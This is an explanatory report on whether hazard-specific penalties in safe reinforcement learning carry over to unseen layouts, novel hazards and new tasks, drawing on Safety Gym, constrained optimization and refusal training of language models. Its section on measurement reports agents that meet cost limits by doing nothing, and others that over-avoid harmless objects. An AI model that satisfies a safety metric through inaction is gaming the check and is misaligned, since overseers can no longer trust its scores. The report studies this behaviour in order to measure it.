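# Whether hazard-specific training penalties generalize to novel hazards and shifted environments

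## What is a hazard-specific penalty, and what would count as generalization?

A hazard-specific penalty is a loss of reward, or an increase in a penalty score, that designers apply during training each time a learning system meets one named danger. Over many trials, the system's behaviour shifts away from whatever triggers the penalty. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Robotics researchers use it to keep simulated machines out of forbidden areas, and companies that build language models use a similar method to make the models decline harmful requests.

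Training covers only some situations. Afterwards, the system may meet the same hazard in a new place, a floor on which its brakes work less well, or a hazard that nobody set a penalty for. Generalization here means that the system still avoids hazards after such a change. We first need to examine what the penalty guarantees in theory, because that guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

### A robot, a goal and a marked circle

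A hazard is any state, object or action that designers want a system to avoid. For example, designers might want a small wheeled robot to cross a simulated room to a goal on the far side without entering a circle on the floor in between. The circle is the hazard.

At every time step, the robot's sensors produce an observation, and a learned rule called the policy turns it into a motor command. The policy is usually a neural network. The robot also receives a reward at each step, a number that is high when the robot gets closer to the goal or reaches it. An episode is one run from a starting arrangement to a time limit. Training runs a great many episodes and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward per episode.

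This reward does not depend on the circle, so if the shortest way to the goal crosses the circle, the policy will learn to cross it. The designers therefore add a second number, the cost, which is 1 for every step the robot spends inside the circle and 0 otherwise. They must then decide how to use the cost in training.

### Two ways to charge

The simpler way is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train the robot on $r - \beta c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer sets once. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing test environments of that name, illustrates the weakness with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving earns more than careful driving, even after the fines.

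The same arithmetic applies to the robot, and it matters for generalization. Suppose that crossing the circle takes 10 steps inside it, and that going round takes 20 extra steps, each of which forgoes 0.1 of reward. The detour then forgoes 2 and crossing incurs a penalty of $10\beta$, so the best policy goes round whenever $\beta$ is above 0.2. In a room where a wall lengthens the detour to 60 extra steps, going round forgoes 6 and the threshold rises to 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the best policy would avoid the circle in the first room and drive through it in the second. The violation in the new layout wouldn't be a failure of learning, because crossing there gives more total reward under the penalty the designers set.

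In Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, the complaint against fixed penalties is that no designer can read the right $\beta$ off a safety requirement before running the training. Too small a value gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a value may leave an agent (the robot together with its policy) that learns nothing at all. Their alternative is to state the acceptable amount of cost and let the algorithm find the price. The standard formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process: a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward, plus one or more cost functions and a limit $d$ on each. With a single cost, the problem is

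$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ its expected total reward per episode and $J_c$ its expected total cost per episode.

The usual way to solve it introduces a multiplier, written $\lambda$, and turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

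In practice, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. If the average is above $d$, it raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess; if the average is below $d$, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. It then updates the policy to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and repeats the process. Each policy update works as in the fixed-subtraction method, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but the algorithm sets $\lambda$ during training, whereas the designer chooses $\beta$ beforehand. The adjustment usually stops when training ends, so the deployed policy is frozen and fitted to the last values of $\lambda$.

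Both forms have drawbacks. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents navigate by camera images, compared them using the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The fixed subtraction reached a compromise between reward and cost but did not ensure that cost fell below the threshold. The multiplier version kept cost close to the threshold, but its constant adjustment made cost oscillate around it, and it often earned the lowest reward of all the methods. A variant that steadies the multiplier with a feedback controller met the threshold consistently. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, another benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, point out that the multiplier method turns a hard constraint into a soft one and has no theoretical guarantee that the final policy satisfies it.

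### The limit is an average over training

Even when the constraint holds, it limits only the average cost over the episodes that training generates, because $J_c(\pi)$ is an expectation. Ray and colleagues set $d$ at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. A policy that satisfies this constraint may still do what the designers wanted it to avoid in 2.5 percent of its steps.

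It may also spread that time very unevenly. If half of the training layouts are roomy and half are cramped, the policy might incur a cost of 0 in the roomy ones and 50 in the cramped ones. The average is 25, which meets the limit, so $\lambda$ stops rising. If the robot is then used in a warehouse where every aisle is cramped, the cost is 50 per episode, twice the limit. Only the mix of layouts has changed; the policy, the kinds of object and the physics are the same. If a share $q$ of the deployment layouts is cramped, the expected cost is $50q$, which exceeds the limit when $q$ is greater than one half.

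Ray and colleagues mention three stricter constraints from the earlier literature: a cap on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate constraint for each state. In the warehouse example, the worst half of the episodes averages 50, so a cap of 25 on that average would have ruled out the policy during training. But designers compute that average only over training episodes, so a kind of room that never came up in training doesn't affect it. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the guarantees of these algorithms as "distribution-dependent".

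### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on simulated robots comes from two related sets of environments. Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a plane, Car steers with two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The robot's task is to reach a goal, press the highlighted button, or push a box to a goal. Ray and colleagues chose five kinds of things to avoid because they behave differently. Marked circles on the floor offer no physical resistance. Safety Gym calls these circles "hazards", but this report uses that word for all five kinds. "Vases" are light blocks that move when the robot bumps them, pillars are rigid, wrong buttons look like goals, and "gremlins" are objects that move on their own. By default, the cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe contact or entry.

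The environment redraws the positions of all objects at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot rely on a memorized route, but the standard set-up has no separate layouts held back for testing. A simulated distance sensor reports each kind of object on its own channel, so the agent does not have to recognize hazards by their appearance. The software reports a penalty for each kind of hazard as well as a pooled penalty, and the published experiments trained agents on the pooled one. The easier goal-seeking environments contain a vase that the agent can hit without penalty, while the harder ones penalize hitting vases. Experimenters can therefore use these environments to test whether a penalty for circles affects behaviour towards vases.

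*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt this collection and added a racing car, an ant-like robot, speed limits, camera-based versions, teams of agents, and tasks such as running along a circle between boundary walls. It also compared 16 algorithms under the same limit of 25.

Agents often exceed the cost limit even in the environments they were trained in. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, Ray and colleagues found that adding a multiplier to PPO cut the excess cost to about 2.6 percent of plain PPO's, but also lost three quarters of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm with a worst-case bound on violations, left 59 percent of the excess, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit by half on the easier goal-seeking task with the Point robot, which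 is about the simplest combination of task and robot available. To show that safety broke down under a shift, researchers therefore have to compare an agent's cost with its measured cost in the training environments, not with the limit the designers set.

### How far from training

"New conditions" covers very different things. The table puts six changes in rough order of their distance from what the penalty acted on.

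| Shift | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Only the positions | The marked circle lies beside the goal instead of in front of it |
| Appearance | The look of the hazard or its surroundings | A robot that steers by camera trained with red circles and meets grey ones |
| Dynamics | The physical effect of an action | A dose of insulin lowers a new patient's blood sugar further than it did in the training patients |
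| Novel hazard, same mechanism | An unpenalized kind that does harm in a familiar way | A robot that paid for touching pillars meets parked carts, which are just as solid and still |
| Novel hazard, new mechanism | An unpenalized kind that does harm in another way | A robot that paid for entering floor circles meets gremlins, which come towards it |
| Deployment | The inputs, tools or task | A policy trained to drive to a goal now has to push a box past the same circles |

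Layout shifts come first because the agent was penalized for this same hazard in training, can still recognize it, and can still avoid it with the same actions. A change in appearance can make the hazard harder to recognize. A change in dynamics doesn't affect recognition, but it can make the learned response fail, as when the robot brakes where it always braked and still slides into the circle. The agent was never penalized for a novel hazard, so any avoidance has to come from the hazard's resemblance to one that was penalized. If the mechanism is the same, the old manoeuvre at least suits the new object. If it is different, the old manoeuvre may not help. Keeping a fixed distance from a gremlin, for example, may fail because the gremlin closes the distance. Deployment comes last mainly because it can combine all the other changes, though the example in the table is a mild one.

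The rows are ordered by how much of the training still applies, not by measured difficulty, and agents can fail dangerously even in the first row. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), by Kenton and colleagues, trained agents on a limited number of environments and tested them in unseen ones from the same distribution. Agents with a perfect training record could still fail dangerously because they had seen too little of the distribution, even though it had not shifted.

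Reusing a cost function in a new task is different from the kind of generalization meant here, though the two are easy to confuse. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a cost function will transfer between tasks better than a reward function, since a rule against striking people is relevant whatever the robot is building. They may well be right, but reusing a cost function means training again with the same penalty. It is harder for a frozen policy to generalize once the penalty has been removed.

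### Measuring it

Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients and called what they found a safety generalization gap: policies that kept within the safety limits on the training patients often broke them on patients they had not seen. As a measure, the gap is the difference between a safety figure under shifted conditions and the same figure under training conditions. For expected cost,

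$$\text{gap} = J_c^{\text{shifted}}(\pi) - J_c^{\text{training}}(\pi).$$

The warehouse robot has a gap of $50 - 25 = 25$. The gap needs the two levels beside it, because a policy that incurs 200 in both settings has a gap of zero and is useless. It also mixes up two causes. If the new environment simply contains more hazards, almost any policy will incur more cost in it, however well it learned. (A policy trained from scratch in the new environment gives some idea of how much cost is unavoidable there.)

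For novel hazards, it is more informative to compare the penalized agent with one that had the same training minus the penalty, because the penalized agent's result is nearly impossible to interpret alone. For example, an agent penalized for touching circles might spend 20 steps per episode in contact with a new kind of object. If the unpenalized agent also spends 20, the penalty had no effect on contact with the new object. If the unpenalized agent spends 60, some effect of the penalty carried over, even though 20 steps of contact is still not safe.

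An agent can also keep its cost low by doing nothing, since a robot that never moves enters no circles. On the goal-seeking task with the four-legged Doggo, Ji and colleagues report two constrained algorithms with a reward of 0.00 and a cost of 0.00, on a scale where unconstrained PPO has a reward of 1. Ray and colleagues found much the same with an earlier implementation. Averaged over all the Doggo environments, PPO with a multiplier came close to satisfying the constraint and earned no reward. These robots had not learned to walk safely, yet their cost would stay low in any layout. Low reward doesn't guarantee safety either. A third algorithm in Ji and colleagues' Doggo comparison also had a reward of 0.00, but its cost reached 90 percent of the limit.

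A milder version is an agent that moves but keeps too far from the hazard. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that must reach a rock on the other side of a pond. The short path along the water's edge risks a fall, but a robot with too strong an incentive for caution takes such a wide path that it never arrives. In a shifted environment, over-avoidance means treating harmless things as dangerous because they resemble a penalized hazard. A test that counts only violations will score this as a success, so it needs to report reward as well, and ideally include harmless objects that look like the hazard. Counting violations per goal reached also helps, since an agent that covers less ground encounters fewer hazards.

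The test must also measure the policy itself. If a separate check (a runtime shield) blocks the policy's actions while it runs, a result with few safety violations may be due to the shield, so it isn't evidence of what the policy learned from the penalty.

### What zero violations can establish

When a test produces no violations, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of episodes. If $p$ is the true probability that an episode contains a violation, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, and any larger $p$ would produce a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. So 100 clean episodes show, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy violates its constraint in fewer than about 3 percent of episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes.

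Drug researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades, because a trial may well end without a single case of a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting such evidence, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that zero detected events do not show a treatment to be harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and the same question applies to a simulator that registers only contact with pillars. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes drug-safety practice, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, but the bound is weaker because each subgroup has fewer samples. If 300 clean episodes are split evenly among ten types of room, the upper bound rises from 1 percent overall to 10 percent for each type.

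The bound requires independent episodes, so a thousand steps within one episode do not count as a thousand trials, and neither do a thousand runs in the same room. It also applies only to the distribution that supplied the episodes. Three thousand clean runs among pillars put the violation rate among pillars below one in a thousand, but they don't bound the rate among gremlins. More elaborate statistical methods have the same limit. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), which uses upper and lower bounds on constraint violation, lists a difference between the states met in training and those met in deployment as one factor that can widen the gap between the two bounds.

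### The counterpart in language models

Refusal training fine-tunes a language model with a score that rises when the model declines a harmful request and falls when it complies. The model is the policy, its text is the action, and compliance is the hazard. The comparison with a simulated robot is imperfect in two ways. A simulator can check whether a robot is inside a circle, but a human rater or a second model has to judge whether a reply was harmful. Developers also often combine the penalty with supervised examples of good refusals, so it is hard to attribute the model's handling of a new kind of request to the penalty alone.

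## Why might a penalty for one hazard affect behaviour towards another?

A penalty for touching pillars gives a robot no information about carts. If a robot trained with that penalty also steers round carts, the cause must be how its network stores what it learned about pillars. The same is true of a language model that learned to decline requests about poisons and then declines one about explosives.

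### What a penalty changes in the network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training changes each weight in proportion to the signal that came through it. For the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to unit $i$, one update is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_i\,x_j,$$

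where $x_j$ is the value of the input, $\delta_i$ is how strongly the unit affected the training error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $x_j$ was zero, the weight stays where it was. A penalty can therefore change only those weights that carried a signal on the occasions that produced the update. (The algorithm spreads the blame for a collision over the steps that led to it, so those occasions include the approach as well as the impact.)

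When a cart later comes into view, the robot behaves differently from an unpenalized robot only to the extent that the cart activates weights that the penalty changed. This may happen because pillars and carts produce similar sensor readings, or because a unit deeper in the network responds to anything solid ahead. A property that a network responds to in this way is called a feature. Whether avoidance carries over depends on the features the network detects in both objects, regardless of whether a person would call both dangerous.

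Penalties are also only a small part of what a robot learns from. Yu, Xu and Zhang point out in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) that violations usually occur in only some states, because most actions are already safe when the robot is far from obstacles. A network trained from scratch probably learns many of its features from the reward for reaching goals, and those features don't necessarily group objects by the harm they do.

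### A worked example

The arithmetic below is an illustration, not evidence. A robot loses 5 points for hitting a pillar and 0.4 points for taking a detour. It estimates how many points it would lose by driving straight through whatever is in front of it, and takes the detour if the estimate exceeds 0.4. A pillar has two features: "solid", which other objects have too, and "pillar", which only pillars have. Each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the features present.

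Each collision raises both weights by the same amount, because both features were present. The error disappears when the weights add up to 5, so each ends at 2.5. Weights of 5 and 0 would fit the penalty just as well, but in a linear model like this one, gradient descent from zero arrives at the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 2.5 and 2.5.

Now the robot meets a cart. The cart is solid, and the weight on its "cart" feature is still zero, so the estimate is 2.5 and the robot goes round it. The penalty for pillars has made the robot avoid a hazard that nobody penalized. The robot will also go round a solid cardboard box that it could push aside without harm, because the estimate for the box is also 2.5. A marked circle on the floor isn't solid and shares no feature with a pillar, so its estimate is 0 and the robot drives across it, however large the penalty for pillars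 was.

Training environments usually contain harmless objects too. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of harmless solid object, each with a feature of its own and a true cost of 0. If the weight on "solid" is $w$, the weight on "pillar" must be $5-w$, and the weight on each harmless object's own feature must be $-w$ to cancel it out. The smallest weights that fit minimize

$$w^2 + (5-w)^2 + n\,w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{5}{n+2}.$$

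| Kinds of harmless solid object in training | Weight on "solid" | Weight on "pillar" | What the robot does at a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Goes round |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | Goes round |
| 4 | 0.83 | 4.17 | Goes round |
| 10 | 0.42 | 4.58 | Goes round |
| 11 | 0.38 | 4.62 | Drives into it |

The estimate for a pillar is 5 in every row, so a test on pillars would show no difference between these robots. But with 11 or more kinds of harmless object, the robot no longer avoids carts or makes needless detours around unfamiliar boxes. The robot can't distinguish a new hazard from a new harmless object if "solid" is the only trained feature they have, so it can't avoid the hazard without also needlessly avoiding the harmless object.

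Penalizing more kinds of hazard has the opposite effect. With $k$ kinds of penalized solid object, the weight on "solid" becomes $5k/(k+n+1)$. If the designers penalize three kinds, the robot does not start driving into carts until there are 34 kinds of harmless object. The example suggests that the variety of penalized hazards should matter more than the size of the penalty on any one of them.

In real networks, features come in degrees and change during training, and units combine them in ways that a sum doesn't capture. A policy also may not contain an explicit estimate of future penalties. Many constrained algorithms train a second network to make this estimate. The "safety critic" of Yu and colleagues predicts the penalties that will follow from an action, and the algorithm uses the prediction to adjust the policy. After training, only the policy determines behaviour, and its responses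 may be cruder than the estimate. For example, if slow driving leads to fewer collisions with pillars, the robot may learn to drive slowly everywhere. It will then hit fewer carts per episode without having learned to respond to carts.

### One sensor channel per object type

The example assumed that the robot senses both a pillar and a cart as solid. In Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium it usually would not, because each kind of object has its own sensor channel. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation page for the goal-seeking task, lists 16 readings each for the goal, the marked circles and the vases. Each set of readings describes how close the nearest objects of that kind are in each direction around the robot.

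This design makes it easy for the agent to cope with new positions. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) observes that an agent with such relative sensors has to learn to reach only one sensor state, zero distance from the goal, wherever the goal is in the room. The same reasoning applies to areas that the agent should avoid. A circle one metre ahead produces the same readings anywhere in the room, so the agent uses the same weights that the penalty changed.

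With a new type of object, the same design removes the overlap. What happens depends on how the experimenter connects the new type:

- The policy may have no inputs for it. A network with 48 inputs has nowhere to receive readings about gremlins, the objects that move on their own, so the robot can't detect a gremlin before it makes contact.
- The experimenter may have reserved a channel that stayed at zero throughout training. By the update rule above, the weights on that channel never moved from their random starting values. When a gremlin appears, the robot's response to it is arbitrary, and might as easily be a turn towards it as a turn away.
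- The channel may have been active in training without any penalty attached. This is the situation of the vase in the easier goal-seeking environment. The harder environment, where hitting vases does incur a cost, has the same 48 inputs, so an experimenter can move a policy from one to the other without altering the network. But the vase was one of the harmless objects during training, and the policy has had every opportunity to learn that vases cost nothing.

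A shared channel has the opposite effect, as the original Safety Gym shows for rewards. Its robot detected the goal and the correct button through the same set of sensors. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) notes that a policy trained to drive to the goal would therefore transfer perfectly to the button-pressing task. To make the test harder, its experiments split the channel in two without changing the goals or buttons themselves. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Objects*, the newer software keeps buttons and goals on separate sensors by default, but it assigns objects to sensors by group, and users can define those groups.

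If a robot with separate channels fails to avoid a new type of hazard, the failure may therefore reflect its sensors more than the penalties. A physical laser scanner measures the distance to whatever surface the beam hits, so pillars, carts and cardboard boxes would share a channel. A robot with such a scanner might avoid all three but would still miss a circle painted on the floor. The same caution applies to the published tests on novel hazards, discussed later.

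### A theorem about new tasks

A new task can lead to unsafe behaviour even when the hazard stays the same, because the safe way to act may change with the task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) claims that this difficulty is partly inherent. It argues that the relation between a task and the safe way to do it is more complex than the relation between a task and any way to do it, so safe behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to do them, even if the learner was perfectly safe on the old ones.

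The formal part concerns a simple system whose state $x$, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, changes according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$. Here $u$ is the agent's action, $w$ is an outside disturbance, and $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the cost of each deviation from the target state. Another matrix, $R$, sets the cost of acting and is the same for every task. A controller is a matrix $K$ that chooses the action by the rule $u = Kx$. For each task, the ordinary controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ minimizes total cost and ignores disturbances. The safe controller $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ minimizes the worst ratio of total cost to total disturbance that an adversary could cause, which engineers call $H_\infty$-robustness.

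An agent that handles many tasks has to learn the whole mapping from $Q$ to $K$ from a sample of tasks. The theorem compares the two mappings by their Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a mapping is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is small, similar tasks have similar controllers and the learner can fill in the gaps between its training tasks. If it is large, the right controller may change sharply somewhere in a gap. The result is

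$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly $A$, $B$ and $R$ reach their extremes in the same direction.

A system whose state is a single number helps show why the two differ. Let $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$. In the paper's closed-form solution, the strength of the safe controller's response grows by $b/(r(1-a)) \approx 0.71$ for each unit of $q$, the single number describing the task, as long as $q$ is below 0.84. The textbook formula for the ordinary controller gives a slope of at most $ab/(r(1-a^2)) \approx 0.16$. Without control, this system loses 70 percent of any displacement at each step, so a controller designed for no disturbance has little to correct, whatever the task. A persistent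 push can build up a displacement that doesn't fade, and the best response then depends much more on how heavily the task penalizes that displacement.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The first is that the system settles quickly without control. This condition can be rearranged as $\|A\| < 1/\big(1+\sqrt{2}\,(1+\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)\big)$. The right-hand side is never more than about 0.41, so the uncontrolled system must lose more than half of any displacement per step. The second is that $A$, $B$, $D$ and $R$ are symmetric and commute, which allows the problem to be split into separate one-dimensional ones. The third is that $A$ and $D$ are non-zero in at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$.

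Even then, the coefficient in front of $\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$ can be smaller than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the safe mapping is steeper. With the constants from one set of the paper's simulations ($\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$), the coefficient is $0.243/\|A\|$, which is 4.9 when $\|A\|$ is 0.05 and falls below 1 once $\|A\|$ exceeds 0.243. The paper stresses that the coefficient can be arbitrarily large, but this happens only as $\|A\|$ approaches zero. The ordinary controller barely depends on the task there, so the ratio grows because its denominator vanishes, and the safe mapping need not become any steeper. The simulations support the claim better than the proof does, because the estimated ratio was consistently above 1, including in 90 random systems that the experimenters did not constrain to meet the assumptions.

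The theorem does not involve penalties, forbidden regions or cost limits, and "safe" in it means able to withstand disturbances. The task changes between training and test, but the kind of danger stays the same. Since the result describes the mapping that has to be learned, it could also apply to a policy trained with penalties, if that policy had to find the robust controller for each new $Q$. But the paper covers only imitation, and it relies on earlier learning theory to connect a steep mapping to actual failure. It gives a reason to doubt that safe behaviour in general survives a change of task, but no particular reason to expect that a penalty for pillars will fail to cover carts.

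### The quadcopter and the customer records

Two of the experiments go beyond the theorem by including situations that the agent must avoid. In each, a student network learns to copy either a safe teacher or an unsafe one that does the same tasks but ignores safety. The table gives the students' errors as percentages. In the first five rows, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, relative to the squared size of the teacher's action. In the last two, it is the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

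| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| Linear system, limited data | Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.006 | 1.45 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.007 | 1.94 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

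Only the cube-avoiding quadcopter had a hazard-specific penalty, which the experimenters applied during the teacher's training. They placed 25 forbidden cubes at fixed random positions in a simulated space, and the teacher learned to fly to a target. The penalty was 2,000 inside a cube and fell off smoothly around it. They phased the penalty in, starting from zero for the first 50 rounds of training, so that the teacher could learn to fly first. The student then copied 3,000 of the teacher's actions on flights to 30 targets, and the experimenters tested it on ten others. Its error on the new targets was about six times that of the student that copied the unsafe teacher.

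The ten test targets came from the 40 on which the teacher had trained, so the comparison doesn't test how the penalized policy performs on a new target. The cubes never moved either, and no new hazard appeared. The student had to extend a set of detours to targets that were new to it. Its input was 15 numbers, 12 for the quadcopter's state and 3 for the target's position. None of them described the cubes, so the student had to store the cubes implicitly, as bends in the flight path that differ from target to target. If a sensor had reported the distance to the nearest cube, much the same response might have worked for every target. The error measures disagreement with the teacher's rotor commands, not entries into cubes, so a student with an error of 1.45 percent may have missed every cube or clipped several.

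In the customer-records experiment, LLaMA-3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, operated business software through a text version of a web browser. It learned from examples produced by GPT-5.2, a much larger model whose instructions contained either seven safety rules or none. The rules required GPT-5.2, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data and before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. LLaMA-3.2 never saw the rules and had to infer them from the examples. The experimenters used 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing, and gave each field that could hold an invalid value a 0.4 probability of being invalid. Moving to new tasks raised LLaMA-3.2's error by 9.5 percentage points when its teacher had the rules and by 1.2 when it didn't.

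The training was all supervised fine-tuning, with no penalty. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference, because the student's action had to match the teacher's character for character, and the safe teacher's actions include free-text warnings. A warning given at the right moment but worded differently would count as an error.

These results are compatible with Ray and colleagues' conjecture about reusing cost functions, since the rule against entering a cube is the same for every target and only the flight path that obeys it differs. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* suggests that a better representation of tasks and safety requirements might simplify the relation between them, in effect giving the policy more useful features to share.

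### What pretraining changes

Unlike the robots in these examples, which began with no features, a language model acquires features by learning to predict a vast amount of text before it goes through refusal training. Text about poisoning, burglary and fraud tends to mention victims, crimes and warnings, so a model that predicts such text well may represent something that all three have in common. If a general feature for harm exists before the first penalty, training can link the penalty to that feature. A later section covers attempts to measure such shared features inside models.

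The same arithmetic gives the opposite result in a second illustrative example. Suppose that refusal training penalizes a model for explaining how to kill a neighbour, a request with two features, "harmful" and the word "kill". Training also contains 11 kinds of harmless request with the same word, such as how to kill a frozen computer program or the weeds in a lawn. "Kill" now takes the place of "solid", so its weight falls to 0.38, and "harmful" takes the place of "pillar" and rises to 4.62. A request to forge a prescription contains no penalized word, but it does activate "harmful", so the model's estimate is 4.62 and it declines.

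Here, harmless examples shift the weight onto a feature that many hazards have, whereas for the robot they shifted it onto one that no other hazard had. The examples also make the model better at handling harmless requests. The two cases differ only in what the remaining feature covers, which was fixed before the penalty began.

The argument depends on the model having a general "harmful" feature and on that feature being accurate. A pretrained model also has narrower features for topics, phrasings and languages. If all the penalized requests concern poison, a "poison" feature fits the penalty as well as the "harmful" feature does. If the "harmful" feature also responds to crime novels, the model would learn to refuse help with fiction.

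Some results at least fit this account. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes MOSAIC, which trains tool-using language models by reinforcement learning on pairs of complete attempts at a task, with a judgement of which attempt was better. The experimenters trained models from three families and tested them on kinds of benchmark outside the training distribution, including harmful tasks, leaks of private data and attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Harmful behaviour fell by up to 50 percent, and performance on harmless tasks stayed level or improved.

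One would expect this breadth if training had acted on general features, but MOSAIC also makes the model run an explicit safety check before each action. The check could produce much of the gain by itself, because it prompts the model to apply what it has already learned about harm to new cases. To separate these two explanations, experimenters would have to train models with the same check and comparisons but different pretraining.

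## Do agents avoid a penalized hazard in layouts they have not seen?

Published safety scores for simulated robots already reflect some generalization to new layouts, because Safety Gym draws a new layout for each episode. Ji and colleagues describe a goal-seeking task in Safety-Gymnasium in which the software also moves the goal each time the robot reaches it and leaves everything else in place. If every episode has a new layout and lasts 1,000 steps, a training run of ten million steps covers 10,000 layouts. A policy that commits few safety violations at the end of such a run does so in layouts it has never seen.

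But the new rooms come from the same random generator as the old ones, so avoiding hazards in them only shows that the policy copes with arrangements similar to those it practised on. It doesn't show whether the policy would avoid new kinds of hazard. It also doesn't show how many layouts the policy needed, because the generator never ran out of them. Measuring that requires training on a fixed set of layouts and testing on others. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) gives this as a reason for using a driving simulator instead of Safety Gym, because the simulator's scenes could be split into 100 for training and 50 for testing.

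### One training map

AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), a collection of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a "Distribution Shift" problem in which an agent trains on only one layout and then has to act in another. The agent can earn the full training reward by memorizing a route, and nothing in its training shows that the route depends on where the danger is.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) ran a version of this test with the same software in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved one cell at a time on a small grid. It gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 50 for a collision and 1 for every step. After the agent had learned the shortest route, they placed obstacles in four cells across that route, and the agent ran into them.

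The agent observed only its own coordinates, so the new obstacles didn't change its inputs and it took the same steps as before. A larger collision penalty in training wouldn't have helped.

A runtime shield with information about the obstacles did prevent the collisions. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacles. Jin and colleagues designed a shield that looks further ahead. If the learned route becomes unsafe within a set number of steps, the shield copies the agent's estimates of how good each nearby move is and recalculates them in a model that blocks unsafe moves. The agent then chooses by the corrected estimates. When the shield looked one step ahead, the agent found detours averaging about 6 percent longer than the shortest safe route, although the policy itself had learned nothing about obstacles in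 new places.

### Lava in a five-by-five grid

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, agents could see the hazard and trained on more than one map. Each map was a 5 by 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. An agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with a reward of 0. In one version the agent saw the whole map from the start, and in the other it saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

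These rewards make the results easier to interpret than those of many later experiments. A robot that faces a fixed penalty for entering a hazard may accept it to avoid a long detour. Here, entering the lava is never worthwhile, because it ends the episode at −1 and waiting gives 0. An agent that enters lava on a test map has therefore made a mistake about a danger it met in training.

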